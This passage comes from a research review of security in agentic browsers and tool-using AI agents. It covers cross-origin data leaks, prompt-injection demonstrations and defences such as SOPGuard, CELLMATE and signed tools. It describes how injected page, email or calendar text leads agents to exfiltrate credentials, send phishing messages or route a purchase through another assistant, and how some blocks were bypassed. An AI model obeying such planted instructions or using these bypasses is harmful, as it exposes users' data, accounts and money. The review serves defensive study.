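| Dispatch | May 14, 2026 | None as of early November 2026 | Hostile content | No |
| `mcp-server-postgres` | Not a flaw in an agent | None to make | Name forged | Yes |

Forgery was the main failure in only one of the 11 cases. Three involved a reading error, three involved a change of owner or content, and four involved hostile content under a genuine name.

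Two packages used somebody else's name. In Browser Use and Claude Code, the attacker would also have to put an approved name somewhere in the address, but a correct comparison would reject both imitations. Even if all four count as imitation, the other seven of the 11 attacks could get past the check without an imitated name.

Stronger proof of identity would therefore have prevented few of these failures on its own. For example, the publisher of `postmark-mcp` could have signed the malicious version as easily as the earlier ones. Postmark's own signature would have been more informative, but only if users knew to require it.

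### How common such flaws are, and whether anyone used them

Eleven cases can't show how often agents check names badly, especially since the cases aren't independent. ClaudeBleed exploited the trust that remained after the fix for ShadowPrompt, and Manifold then examined the fix for ClaudeBleed. Six of the cases involve Anthropic's products, but that could simply be because those products are popular, researchers find them interesting, or a first discovery led to others.

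Researchers also find it easier to examine code they can read. Browser Use is open source, and anyone who installs a browser extension receives its code. If a company checks an agent's permissions on its own servers, outsiders can only try inputs and watch the results.

Published reports contain little evidence of real attacks. The clear exception is `postmark-mcp`, whose publisher sent users' emails to an outside address. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) records only a proof of concept for the Browser Use flaw. Tenable writes that nobody exploited MCPoison before its disclosure, and Forever Security reported no real attacks on the five browser assistants or Dispatch.

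These statements can't rule out attacks that nobody noticed. A malicious prompt that reaches Claude as if the user had written it may look like an ordinary request in the records, and LayerX showed that an attacker could make Claude delete an email after sending it. In the ForcedLeak case, Salesforce described its patches in its published statement but didn't say whether anyone had misused the lapsed domain before Noma found it.

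None of the 11 cases involves a window title or an app's display name. Perhaps few agents grant permissions based on those, or perhaps researchers haven't tested them much, since several makers of desktop agents don't disclose which name their software checks.

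## Tests of agentic browsers and attacks observed on the web

An agentic browser usually works in the user's sessions, so its agent can reach any website where the user is signed in. The same-origin policy restricts only scripts, so it doesn't stop the agent from carrying data between those sites. In 2026, researchers and security companies tested what this allows in publicly available browsers, and one company found instructions for agents on live websites.

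### What seven browsers let their agents read

For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested the latest stable Mac versions of seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built test pages on two domains and asked each agent to summarise the pages, answer questions about them or type into them. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, has two rows in the table because it behaved differently in Agent Mode, in which the agent can click and type.

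| Set-up | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types when the user asks | Types when told to do what the page says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
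| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

The browsers differ in what they read, even where one would expect a common rule. Copilot in Edge read every open tab without asking but seemed not to detect frames within pages. Comet read frames from other origins but did not read every open tab without asking. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude in Chrome also read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

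A "No" in the table can mean that the agent was unable to do something or that its model declined. Firefox's agent was clearly unable, because it receives only the outer page's text, and only after the user clicks a button. The reason is less clear for Atlas without Agent Mode. Its summaries sometimes included text from frames in early trials but not in later ones, so the model may have learned not to mention text it still received.

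The first version of the design that Parker described tracked only the origins where the agent could act, which may explain why Gemini could still read frames from other origins.

#### The attack on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete cross-origin data theft only in Atlas, in Agent Mode. The attack uses a page that contains a frame from another site. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads both the page and the frame, one of which contains hostile instructions to enter the summary into a form that sends it to the attacker.

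This worked in both directions. A hostile page could steal from a frame inside it, although sites with private data often block other sites from framing them. A hostile frame could also steal from the page around it, which is more worrying because an advertisement in a webmail page is a frame that could do this.

Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, since their agents could read the frame and type into the page. However, their models refused when the user told them to do what the page said. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try more sophisticated injections and expect that some would work. They write that OpenAI has acknowledged that perfect protection within the model is impossible, though in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), the company made the slightly weaker claim that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

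Claude in Chrome could also run its own scripts in any page or frame, which the agents in the other six browsers did not do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used this ability to show how an agent could forge a user's actions on another site, but their demonstration did not include a working prompt injection.

The experiments also revealed a risk that needs no injection, because some agents combined information from different sites in their chat memory. Near the end, Comet correctly listed all the animals that a fictional Alice had said she liked on various test pages. If one of those pages had been hostile, Comet could have included its claim in the list. An agent might recognise a fake bank page during a visit, but give the user that page's phone number months later because the memory no longer shows which site the number came from.

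#### How the vendors replied

Three accounts of the vendors' replies disagree about Firefox and Perplexity. In all three, Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings, OpenAI declined the report and Anthropic didn't reply. According to the paper, Firefox and Perplexity didn't reply either. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's web page, updated on April 15, lists Firefox both as declining and as not replying, and leaves out Perplexity. According to the University of Washington's news article, Perplexity declined and Firefox didn't reply. Most likely, Perplexity declined after the paper was finished, and the web page mistakenly lists Firefox instead of Perplexity as declining.

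OpenAI's stated reason was that the report lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. That fairly describes the test in which the user told the agent to obey the page, but it doesn't address why the agent could read the frame at all. Microsoft partly funded the study through gifts, and its browser was among the more restricted ones.

### How often agents carry data between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents carry data from one site to another. In its benchmark, SOPBench, an agent first completes a task on a page with private data, such as an airline account or an inbox. It then does an ordinary task on a second site that contains a hostile request for the data. The agent no longer has the first page open, but the data is still in its record of the session.

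The benchmark combines ten kinds of private page with five kinds of destination (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms). Nearly all the pages are synthetic copies. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker asked for, so partial leaks don't count.

Wang and colleagues tested each of the 50 combinations three times on Atlas and on Comet, using hand-written attack text and operating both browsers by hand. Three runs are too few to judge any one combination, but the totals are more informative. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%), and Comet in between 61% and 67%, depending on its model. Comet had refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple test a few months earlier, but given these leak rates, that refusal wasn't evidence of much protection.

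Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs when the destination was Google Forms, but in only 12 of 30 when it was GitHub. The attacker owned the form and could write everything on it, whereas on GitHub they could only post an issue or a comment. People also expect to enter personal details in a form, so the request may have looked less strange there.

For three open-source agents, Wang and colleagues ran each combination 100 times and also had a language model optimise the hostile text. With GPT-5.4, one of these agents, BrowserOS, leaked information to Reddit in an average of 20% of runs when the text was hand-written and in just over half when it was optimised.

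BrowserOS also moved data across origins in every run of a test with no attacker. The user asked it to summarise a whole page and put the summary in a text box on that page, and the page contained a frame from another site. The user may not have known that part of the page came from elsewhere, or that the page's owner could read the text box, though the agent arguably did as it was told. Wang and colleagues saw no such transfers when the agent visited two separate pages and neither contained hostile text.

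### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues then built a defence called SOPGuard into BrowserOS. It keeps track of where the agent's information came from:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin as a label.
2. When the agent produces new text, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used, and gives the new text all of their labels.
3. Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels on the text with that page's origin.
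4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the agent and shows the user both origins, with buttons to approve or deny.

Let $x$ be the text to be typed, $J$ the stored items from which the model says it derived $x$, $O_j$ the labels on item $j$, and $o(k)$ the origin of the destination page. SOPGuard asks the user whenever

$$O_x = \bigcup_{j \in J} O_j \nsubseteq \{o(k)\}$$

SOPGuard tries to label new text with only the relevant origins, because labeling it with every origin visited so far would lead to constant interruptions for the user. With GPT-5.4 and o3, the average overlap between its labels and those of human annotators was at least 0.955 out of 1 for up to ten origins. GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

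SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on the benchmark to zero. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the agent completed about as many as before. The defence also makes the agent more expensive to run because it calls the model more often.

The figure of zero presumably depends on counting every interrupted transfer as stopped. Users would approve some of these transfers, often rightly. In the train-ticket errand, the last step requires moving details from the railway's site to an expenses website, and SOPGuard would ask about it. Frequent permission requests could also make users less attentive to a hostile one.

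The comparison in step 3 runs in code, but the model often supplies the label, and it has read the hostile page. An attacker can therefore try to persuade the model that the text came only from the current site. Wang and colleagues tried this in 100 cases. Hand-written attempts had almost no effect, and optimised ones raised the violation rate slightly. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

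Searching pages for hostile text was a poor alternative. None of the five detectors tested had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed almost nothing, but it flagged 6% to 44% of clean pages, depending on the site.

### Attacks by security companies

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes attacks on several browsers, which it leaves unnamed because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. It breaks the attacks down into data transfers that are each part of the agent's normal work but together steal the user's data. Hostile text enters the agent's chat, private data enters the chat from a site where the user is signed in, and a web request then sends the private data out.

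The agents sent the user's login cookies with their own requests, so instructions on one page could make them fetch private data from another. In a different attack, the agent silently signed the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might enter private information. Restricting requests to approved domains didn't always stop leaks. The agent could put data in a search query or the name of a non-existent subdomain of an approved site, and the attacker could observe the query or the lookup.

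Trail of Bits proposes an extension of the same-origin policy that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If $O$ is the set of origins whose content has entered the chat, the agent may send requests to

$$\begin{cases} \text{any origin} & \text{if } |O| = 0 \\ \text{the one origin in } O & \text{if } |O| = 1 \\ \text{no origin} & \text{if } |O| \geq 2 \end{cases}$$

This is stricter than SOPGuard and harder to deceive, but it would prevent a lot of useful work. Trail of Bits recommends treating a web search as content from several origins. Read literally, that would let the agent in the train-ticket errand search for the railway but not open its site afterwards.

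#### A puzzle that led to a real account

LayerX tested five agentic browsers (Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and Claude's Chrome extension with a puzzle game that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. The last step was to open another page of the game and copy some text. That page redirected to the user's code repository on GitHub, which contained login credentials planted for the test. All six tools copied the credentials and gave them to the attacker's page.

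The instruction mentioned only an address on the game's own site, so checking that address wouldn't have revealed the destination. A check after the redirect would have shown GitHub, a genuine site that many programmers would have approved. LayerX doesn't say how many trials it ran, so the result shows that the attack could work on each tool, but not how reliably. The attack became public in June 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

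#### Zenity's attacks on five browsers

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, published attacks on Comet in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026). At the Black Hat security conference in August, Zenity presented attacks on Comet, Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge.

In one demonstration, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment under the post sent the agent to the attacker's site, and from there it went to WhatsApp and sent phishing messages to all the user's contacts. In another, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's code prevents the agent from pressing the final purchase button, and Zenity couldn't get past that limit, so Atlas instead asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the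 order. Rufus did, which made it a confused deputy.

The attack on Claude began with an email. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, a user who asked for a summary of recent emails could lose the contents of their inbox and control of their Slack and X accounts, because the agent passed on verification codes that arrived by email. Zenity's overview of the research, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, says the attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting.

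Some failures also involved misread names. After Zenity showed that a calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer, Perplexity blocked local file addresses. Zenity got past the block twice by writing the address in a different form. It also bypassed Gemini's and Edge's blocks on pages served from the user's own computer.

An attacker could also plant false entries in the browser's history with one click, and the agents later treated them as facts about the user. In one demonstration, this led Gemini to delete servers from the user's cloud account.

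#### Replies and fixes

The table compares the five large vendors' replies to the Washington study, LayerX and Zenity.

| Vendor | Washington study | LayerX | Zenity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Declined | Fixed, according to LayerX | Acknowledged, no patch |
| Anthropic | No reply | Patch failed, according to LayerX | Classified as "informative", no patch by August |
| Perplexity | Probably declined | Closed the report | Blocked local files, and Zenity bypassed the block |
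| Google | Acknowledged | Not tested | Notified before publication |
| Microsoft | Acknowledged | Not tested | Notified before publication |

According to Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI on January 11, 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the report on February 17. No patch followed, which Zenity considers fair because the agent was doing what its makers designed it to do. Some vendors also described the behaviour as intended, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. In the talk *PleaseFix*, Zenity co-founder Bargury (2026) likewise calls these behaviours "design choices, not vulnerabilities".

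That explanation is only partly convincing. OpenAI designed Atlas to work across sites, but it also blocked the agent from completing a purchase, and that limit held when the agent reached the purchase button. The other defences Zenity encountered in Atlas relied on a model to detect suspicious pages or actions, and Zenity eventually got past all of them.

### Why approving genuine sites wasn't enough

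These tests used the genuine GitHub, WhatsApp, Amazon and Gmail sites. If the user had approved them, the sites would have passed an exact domain comparison or a web certificate check, and the attack would have continued. Zenity attributes the problem to agents that can read from one source and act on another in a signed-in session.

When software checks an action against a list of approved domains, it looks at where the agent is now. It doesn't consider where the agent got the text it is about to type, or who wrote the instruction it is following. A user who approves $n$ sites therefore also allows data to move along

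$$n(n-1)$$

routes between them, counting each direction separately. Ten approved sites give 90 routes, and the user probably hasn't thought about most of them.

Shorter lists reduce this risk considerably, since two sites have only two routes between them, one in each direction. In LayerX's test, a list made only for the game would have kept the agent out of GitHub if the software checked the address after the redirect. Domain permissions are therefore still worth having, especially if they apply to a single task, but they don't control what the agent carries between the sites on the list.

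SOPGuard's origin tracking addresses those transfers but misses attacks within one site. Trail of Bits sent a hostile direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked for a summary, the agent collected the names of contacts or parts of other messages. It could send them to the attacker through Instagram's own chat if it had a tool for typing there. The data would then start and end at the same origin, so the transfer would not trigger a SOPGuard permission request.

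### Hostile instructions on live websites

All the attacks above were tests. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found two real campaigns aimed at agents. In both, the attackers manipulated search rankings so agents would be more likely to find their pages, and hid instructions where people wouldn't see them.

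One site posed as documentation for a Python library. The attackers used it to tell agents working on a coding task that they needed to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to their own cryptocurrency wallet. They also tried to deceive human programmers with the site. The other site used a misspelling of the domain name of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it above others.

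The DeBank site relied on a false name, unlike most of the researchers' attacks. It targeted agents that were still choosing which site to visit, before any permission rule applied.

Zscaler tested both sites with its own agent and 26 models. Four models, including versions of Llama and Gemini, made the fraudulent payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site to be legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. When given the real site for comparison, no model made this mistake. Ahmed and colleagues had found a similar benefit from giving models the official domain.

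These results show that attackers are trying and that some models would comply. The payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox, so the results don't show that anyone lost money. Four out of 26 is not the share of agents at risk, because people don't use the 26 models equally often and real agents may have spending limits or approval steps.

Mascellino's article also links to an earlier report of ten hostile prompts found on live sites. Neither count shows what share of web pages contain such prompts or how often agents obey them.

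Public records don't always distinguish between attempts, tests and losses. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes the flaws from Zenity's presentation as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property". The summary is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The events it describes were researchers' demonstrations, so counting such entries as harm would overstate how many people these attacks have affected.

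## Trials of defences that rely on stronger evidence of identity

A permission check can avoid relying on names that outsiders can set by looking up which button lies under a click, reading the request the browser is about to send, or comparing a tool's code with the code the user approved. Researchers have built prototypes of all three, but tested them mostly against attacks they had written themselves.

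### Rules tied to the element under the click

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, an operating system service that checks an agent's actions. Its rules depend on both the action and what the user asked for. If the user asked to delete a particular file, for example, the request must name that file. If the user asked for a general clean-up, the file must be old and in a temporary folder.

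Before the agent runs, a language model reads an app's documentation or source code, picks out the functions that could do harm, predicts why a user might want each one, and writes rules for each purpose. Developers can review and correct the rules. While the agent is working, CSAgent does the following:

1. A language model works out the purpose from the user's own request.
2. Before each click, CSAgent captures the list of elements on the screen and finds the one at the click's coordinates.
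3. It uses the element's package name, class and resource ID to look up the function that the click would trigger.
4. It allows the click only if every rule for that function and purpose holds.
5. If a rule fails, it asks the user or tells the agent why, so that the agent can try another way.

Let $P_f(i)$ be the rules for function $f$ when the user's purpose is $i$, and $c$ the current facts, such as the recipient of an email. Step 4 then requires

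$$\forall \rho \in P_f(i): \ \rho(c) = \text{true}$$

CSAgent doesn't use a button's visible text to look up its rules. LayerX misled Claude by relabelling a "Share" button on a web page, but a similar false label in an Android app wouldn't change which rules CSAgent applied.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents call tools and read hostile text, the attack success rate fell from 46.61% to 0%. The rate was 0.11% in a test of command-line agents and 1.21% in a test on Android. In those two tests, Gong and colleagues paired a user's request with an action that didn't fit it, so these tests measured how well the rules detect a mismatch, not how a live agent behaves under attack.

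CSAgent added only 1.99% to the agents' running time on average. Its effect on task completion is less clear, since the paper's introduction gives a drop of 5.42% and its evaluation gives an average drop of 15.58%. On AgentDojo, agents under attack completed 54.26% of their tasks without CSAgent and 41.61% with it. After an automated revision of the rules, they completed 54.23%, and still no attack succeeded. However, the revision used logs from the same tests, so this result is weak evidence of how the revised rules would handle new tasks.

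CSAgent treats the operating system and apps as trusted, so it doesn't protect against an app that hides misleading text for agents, like the altered Android apps that Li and colleagues tested. Writing rules for a graphical app also requires the app's source code, which many developers don't publish.

### Planning without seeing the screen

CaMeL is a design for tool-calling agents in which the planning model never reads untrusted content. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted it to computer-use agents. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program, with branches for the situations it predicts. Ordinary code runs the program and calls another model to answer narrow questions about the screen, such as where a button is or whether a cookie notice is visible. The code uses the answers to choose between branches.

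The planner finishes writing the program before the agent opens a web page, so the page can't add a step to it. The defence relies on where an instruction came from, so the agent doesn't need to judge whether the page's text is trustworthy.

The difficulty is that the planner has to anticipate everything. Its programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of a large model's performance on OSWorld and improves a small model's by up to 19%. Both figures count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The table shows how much difference this makes. Each row appears to cover the tasks that the agent had solved without the defence.

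| Agent | Tasks | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

So with only one attempt, Claude kept less than a third of its earlier successes. The 19% improvement is the increase from the 24.4% of all tasks that UI-TARS solved without the defence to the 29.0% it solved with the defence and three attempts. On the first attempt, the defended agent solved about 22%, slightly fewer than the undefended one. Someone would also have to identify the successful attempt, which is hard if the failed ones have already changed files or sent messages. The defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for).

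An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes, an attack that Foerster and colleagues call Branch Steering. Suppose the program includes a step to close any cookie notice. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can then get the agent to click on it and land on the attacker's site without taking any action outside the plan.

The researchers tried two extra checks. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code exposed the fake notice in only some banners. A check by a different model reliably separated fake notices from real ones only when it also rejected many harmless pages. An advertisement with subtly altered pixels got past both checks. The researchers assumed that the attacker could roughly predict the plan, which is realistic for cookie notices but much less so for a bank transfer.

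### Rules on web requests

A rule about the destination could stop a click on a fake cookie notice from reaching the attacker's site, whether or not the model identified the notice as fake. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, December 2025) proposed a system of such rules. It starts from a problem that Christodorescu and colleagues also raised, that a click's coordinates have no fixed meaning. But when a click changes something on a website, the browser normally sends the site's server a request, which does have a fixed meaning.

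Under the proposal, each website publishes an *agent sitemap*, which lists the requests that matter for security and gives each a plain name. On Amazon, these names could be "view cart" and "place order". The site's developers, or another trusted party, then write policies for these actions, such as allowing an order only below a chosen amount. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets are coarser because they permit reading or acting on a whole origin.

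When the user gives the agent a task, a language model predicts which sites the task requires and selects the smallest sufficient set of policies. The model's only inputs are the user's request and the policy descriptions, so a hostile page can't influence the selection. A dialog prompts the user to confirm the policies. A browser extension then checks every request and blocks any that the policies don't permit, including requests to unrelated sites.

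Meng and colleagues tested this on GitLab with two tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. They wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent and tried, for instance, to delete a project or create an access token. The extension blocked all 12. This confirms that the enforcement works, but the result was expected because none of the 12 actions was on the permitted list.

Selecting the right policies is less certain. Across three types of website, the three models tested chose the correct set of policies in 94% to 100% of tasks. When a shopping task also required the model to fill in a value, such as a price limit, accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%. A correct limit can still be too weak, because an agent with a limit of $50 per order could place two orders of $49. CELLMATE can prevent this by counting requests.

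A series of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without the extension, 14.9 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.0 seconds with 300. The study didn't measure how many ordinary tasks would fail across different websites.

CELLMATE doesn't check what an agent writes in a permitted comment, so a hijacked agent could still put private data there. It also doesn't cover WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates. Adoption may be the largest obstacle. The researchers wrote GitLab's sitemap by hand, and somebody would have to write one for every other website and keep them all current.

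CELLMATE refuses access if the user's request doesn't make clear which site to use. The agent would therefore get no permissions from "Book a train ticket for Thursday", but would get them if the user named the railway's site. This prevents search results from determining which site the agent can access. But a user who names a look-alike by mistake would still authorise it, and the look-alike's owner could publish a sitemap too.

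### Checking the click target and the stated reason

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, extend Hardy's idea to agents that misread the screen. Let $s'$ be the screenshot as the model perceives it and $a = f(s')$ the click it chooses. A visual confused deputy event occurs if

$$e_{\text{actual}}(a) \neq e_{\text{perceived}}(a)$$

where $e_{\text{actual}}(a)$ is the element that the click hits on the real display and $e_{\text{perceived}}(a)$ is the one the model meant to hit. The cause can be an ordinary mistake, a doctored screenshot or a screen that changed before the click. In a demonstration that didn't involve a language model, a compromised agent program swapped the pictures of two buttons in a screenshot, so a click on what looked like a routine button opened a dialog for resetting passwords.

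The defence runs outside the agent and checks each click in two ways. It crops the part of the screen around the click and compares it with example pictures of permitted and restricted controls. It also compares the model's stated reason for the click with example descriptions of permitted and restricted actions. If either comparison points to a restricted action, the defence blocks the click. The two checks together take about 14 milliseconds.

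The researchers tested it on 260 screenshots of professional software, with one correct click and three simulated wrong clicks on each. The defence caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks (its recall) and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones (its specificity). But three-quarters of the clicks in this test were wrong, which would be unusual for a useful agent. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 clicks, of which 10 have the wrong target. The defence would catch about 9 of those 10. It would also stop about 111 of the 990 correct clicks. The share of blocked clicks that were really wrong would be

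$$\frac{0.874 \times 10}{0.874 \times 10 + 0.112 \times 990} \approx 7\%$$

A user who had to review all 120 blocked clicks would probably soon start approving them without looking.

Liu and colleagues argue that wrong clicks are common and cite a benchmark in which 56.7% of agents' actions missed their target. However, their figures on agents' accuracy come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. If current agents miss less often, a larger share of the blocked clicks will be false alarms.

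The two checks cover different problems. In 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send", checking the picture detected none of the dangerous actions, while checking the stated reason detected all of them. In another 13 scenarios, the defence blocked all seven harmful actions but also two of the six safe ones. Only one of the seven harmful actions involved a mismatch between the intended and actual targets. The defence caught the other six because it classed the button itself as dangerous.

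This defence relies on a button's appearance rather than a name, but the owner of a website or app can choose the appearance too. A harmful button that looks like a permitted one could therefore pass the picture check. The defence also can't detect harmful text that the agent types, or clicks that are harmful only in combination.

### Binding approval to a signature or hash

After MCPoison, Cursor began to require new approval whenever a project's configuration entry changed, but many other approvals still carry over to new content. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, reports that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes the same weakness in skills, packages of instructions that users install to extend an agent. Approval is tied to the skill's identity, so it still applies after the skill is modified.

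*ETDI* (2025) proposes that providers sign each version of a tool's definition. The client would verify the signature and ask the user to approve the tool again after any change.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, ties an agent's access to a hash of its whole set of tools. The agent's certificate contains the hash, and software recomputes it when the agent requests access. If someone has added or changed a tool, the hashes differ and the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new set. A basic verification takes 97 microseconds. In a test, a wider system that includes this check detected all seven attack scenarios with no false alarms. The test shows that the mechanism works, but seven scenarios written by the system's designer are not enough to give a reliable detection rate.

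Zhou's hash covers the source code of an open-source tool, but only the public description of a closed one, such as its name, version and accepted arguments. The operator of a remote service could therefore change what the service does, and the hash would still match.

A hash of the code would have detected the malicious update to `postmark-mcp`. But the user would then have seen a request to approve the update, and most people cannot tell a malicious update from a routine one.

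*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) measured the effect of adding certificates and message authentication to MCP. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time without these additions and 12.4% with them, with a median delay of 2.4 to 8.3 milliseconds per message. The system also isolated servers from each other and labelled where messages came from, so the reduction can't be attributed entirely to stronger identity. Indirect prompt injection remained the most successful type of attack, at 18.4%.

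#### Which files the hash should cover

A hash protects only the content it covers. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) studied software deployments in which a person approves one file but the run also reads several others. In one example, the approved file stays the same, but an edit to another file gives the deployed program permission to write to a storage area.

Hossen examined 5,251 changes in the history of 20 public software projects. Of these, 542 altered a file that the run reads, and 296 of them (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. A hash of the approved file alone would have missed all 296. These were ordinary edits by developers, not attacks. Hashing every file that the run reads would catch them, but it would require new approval for about 10% of all changes instead of about 5%.

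Someone has to list those files, and coding agents don't do this consistently. Codex and Claude Code covered every necessary file in 59 of 62 runs, but they chose as many as five different sets for the same task. Two of the three failures left out all the files that described the deployment, and the record didn't show the omission. Hossen recommends that the checking program compute the hash itself and treat the agent's list only as a suggestion. The program could, for example, compare that list with the files the deployment tool reports using. This still wouldn't cover software that the run downloads from elsewhere.

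#### Signed tools that leak data

A tool can also be malicious in the exact version that the user approved. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a properly signed tool for reading text from scanned documents. The tool worked, but it also kept data from earlier documents and added it to later requests, which went to a server the tool was allowed to use. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta, blocked an attempt to send data to an unapproved server but missed this leak in every trial, because it checks where the tool sends data but not which data it sends.

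Aun and colleagues propose limiting what the tool can see. Each call runs in a fresh copy of the tool, which receives only the data the call's destination is allowed to have. The system then discards the copy. If a call involves an invoice and a salary sheet but the outside server may see only the invoice, the copy that contacts the server never receives the salary sheet.

The researchers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs with this method, while the alternatives leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. In a separate test, an agent completed all seven ordinary tasks, but seven tasks are too few to show how often the method would disrupt normal work.

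This protection doesn't depend on who made the tool or whether its code is trustworthy. But someone has to label the data correctly and decide which servers may receive it. The protection also doesn't stop a tool from sending a harmful command, such as one to delete records, to a permitted server.

### What people approve

Many of these defences ask a person to decide when they can't. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people make such decisions. Each of the 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. For another, a model decided which actions needed approval. A third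 group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Approves every action | Model decides when to ask | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

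Standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants set 114 of 140 rules to "ask" and then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The 66.8% figure partly reflects who was asked, since people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the standing-rules group, so the comparison isn't fully random. The difference from the group that approved every action was statistically significant, but the difference from the model-assisted group wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

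Other studies also suggest no single set of rules would suit everyone. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people which data a future assistant could share with which apps. According to a summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), the 203 US participants disagreed widely, and the same person might share their location with one app but not another. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that participants understood agents mainly through what they could see, and that trust, time and fatigue partly determined how closely they monitored an agent.

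The approval requests in Yan's study described each action truthfully, but participants who saw every request still let about 40% of the unrequested actions through. They approved 94.1% of the actions that the task did require, so they would probably approve a forged request about 94% of the time if it looked exactly like a required one. More careful users wouldn't solve this, because they would also approve the genuine request and couldn't tell the two apart on the screen.

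An approval dialog can therefore mislead the user if it displays a name that can be spoofed. If the program copies a window title, an app label or a tool's description into the dialog, whoever wrote that text influences the user's decision. Hossen notes that some programs also rely on the agent to describe the action that needs approval. An agent that has mistaken one site for another would then repeat its mistake to the user.

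The problem remains even when software interprets the text first. Yan built a classifier that reads a tool's name, description and accepted arguments to decide which of a user's rules apply. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Those tools had ordinary descriptions, and Yan didn't test deliberately misleading ones.

A dialog is more useful if it shows evidence that the other party can't set, such as the verified signer of an app or the address of a tool's server. SOPGuard's requests similarly show the origins that data would move between. But the user still has to read this evidence correctly. An accurate dialog for `bankofthevvest.com` would still show the name that deceived most of the participants in Dhamija and colleagues' study.
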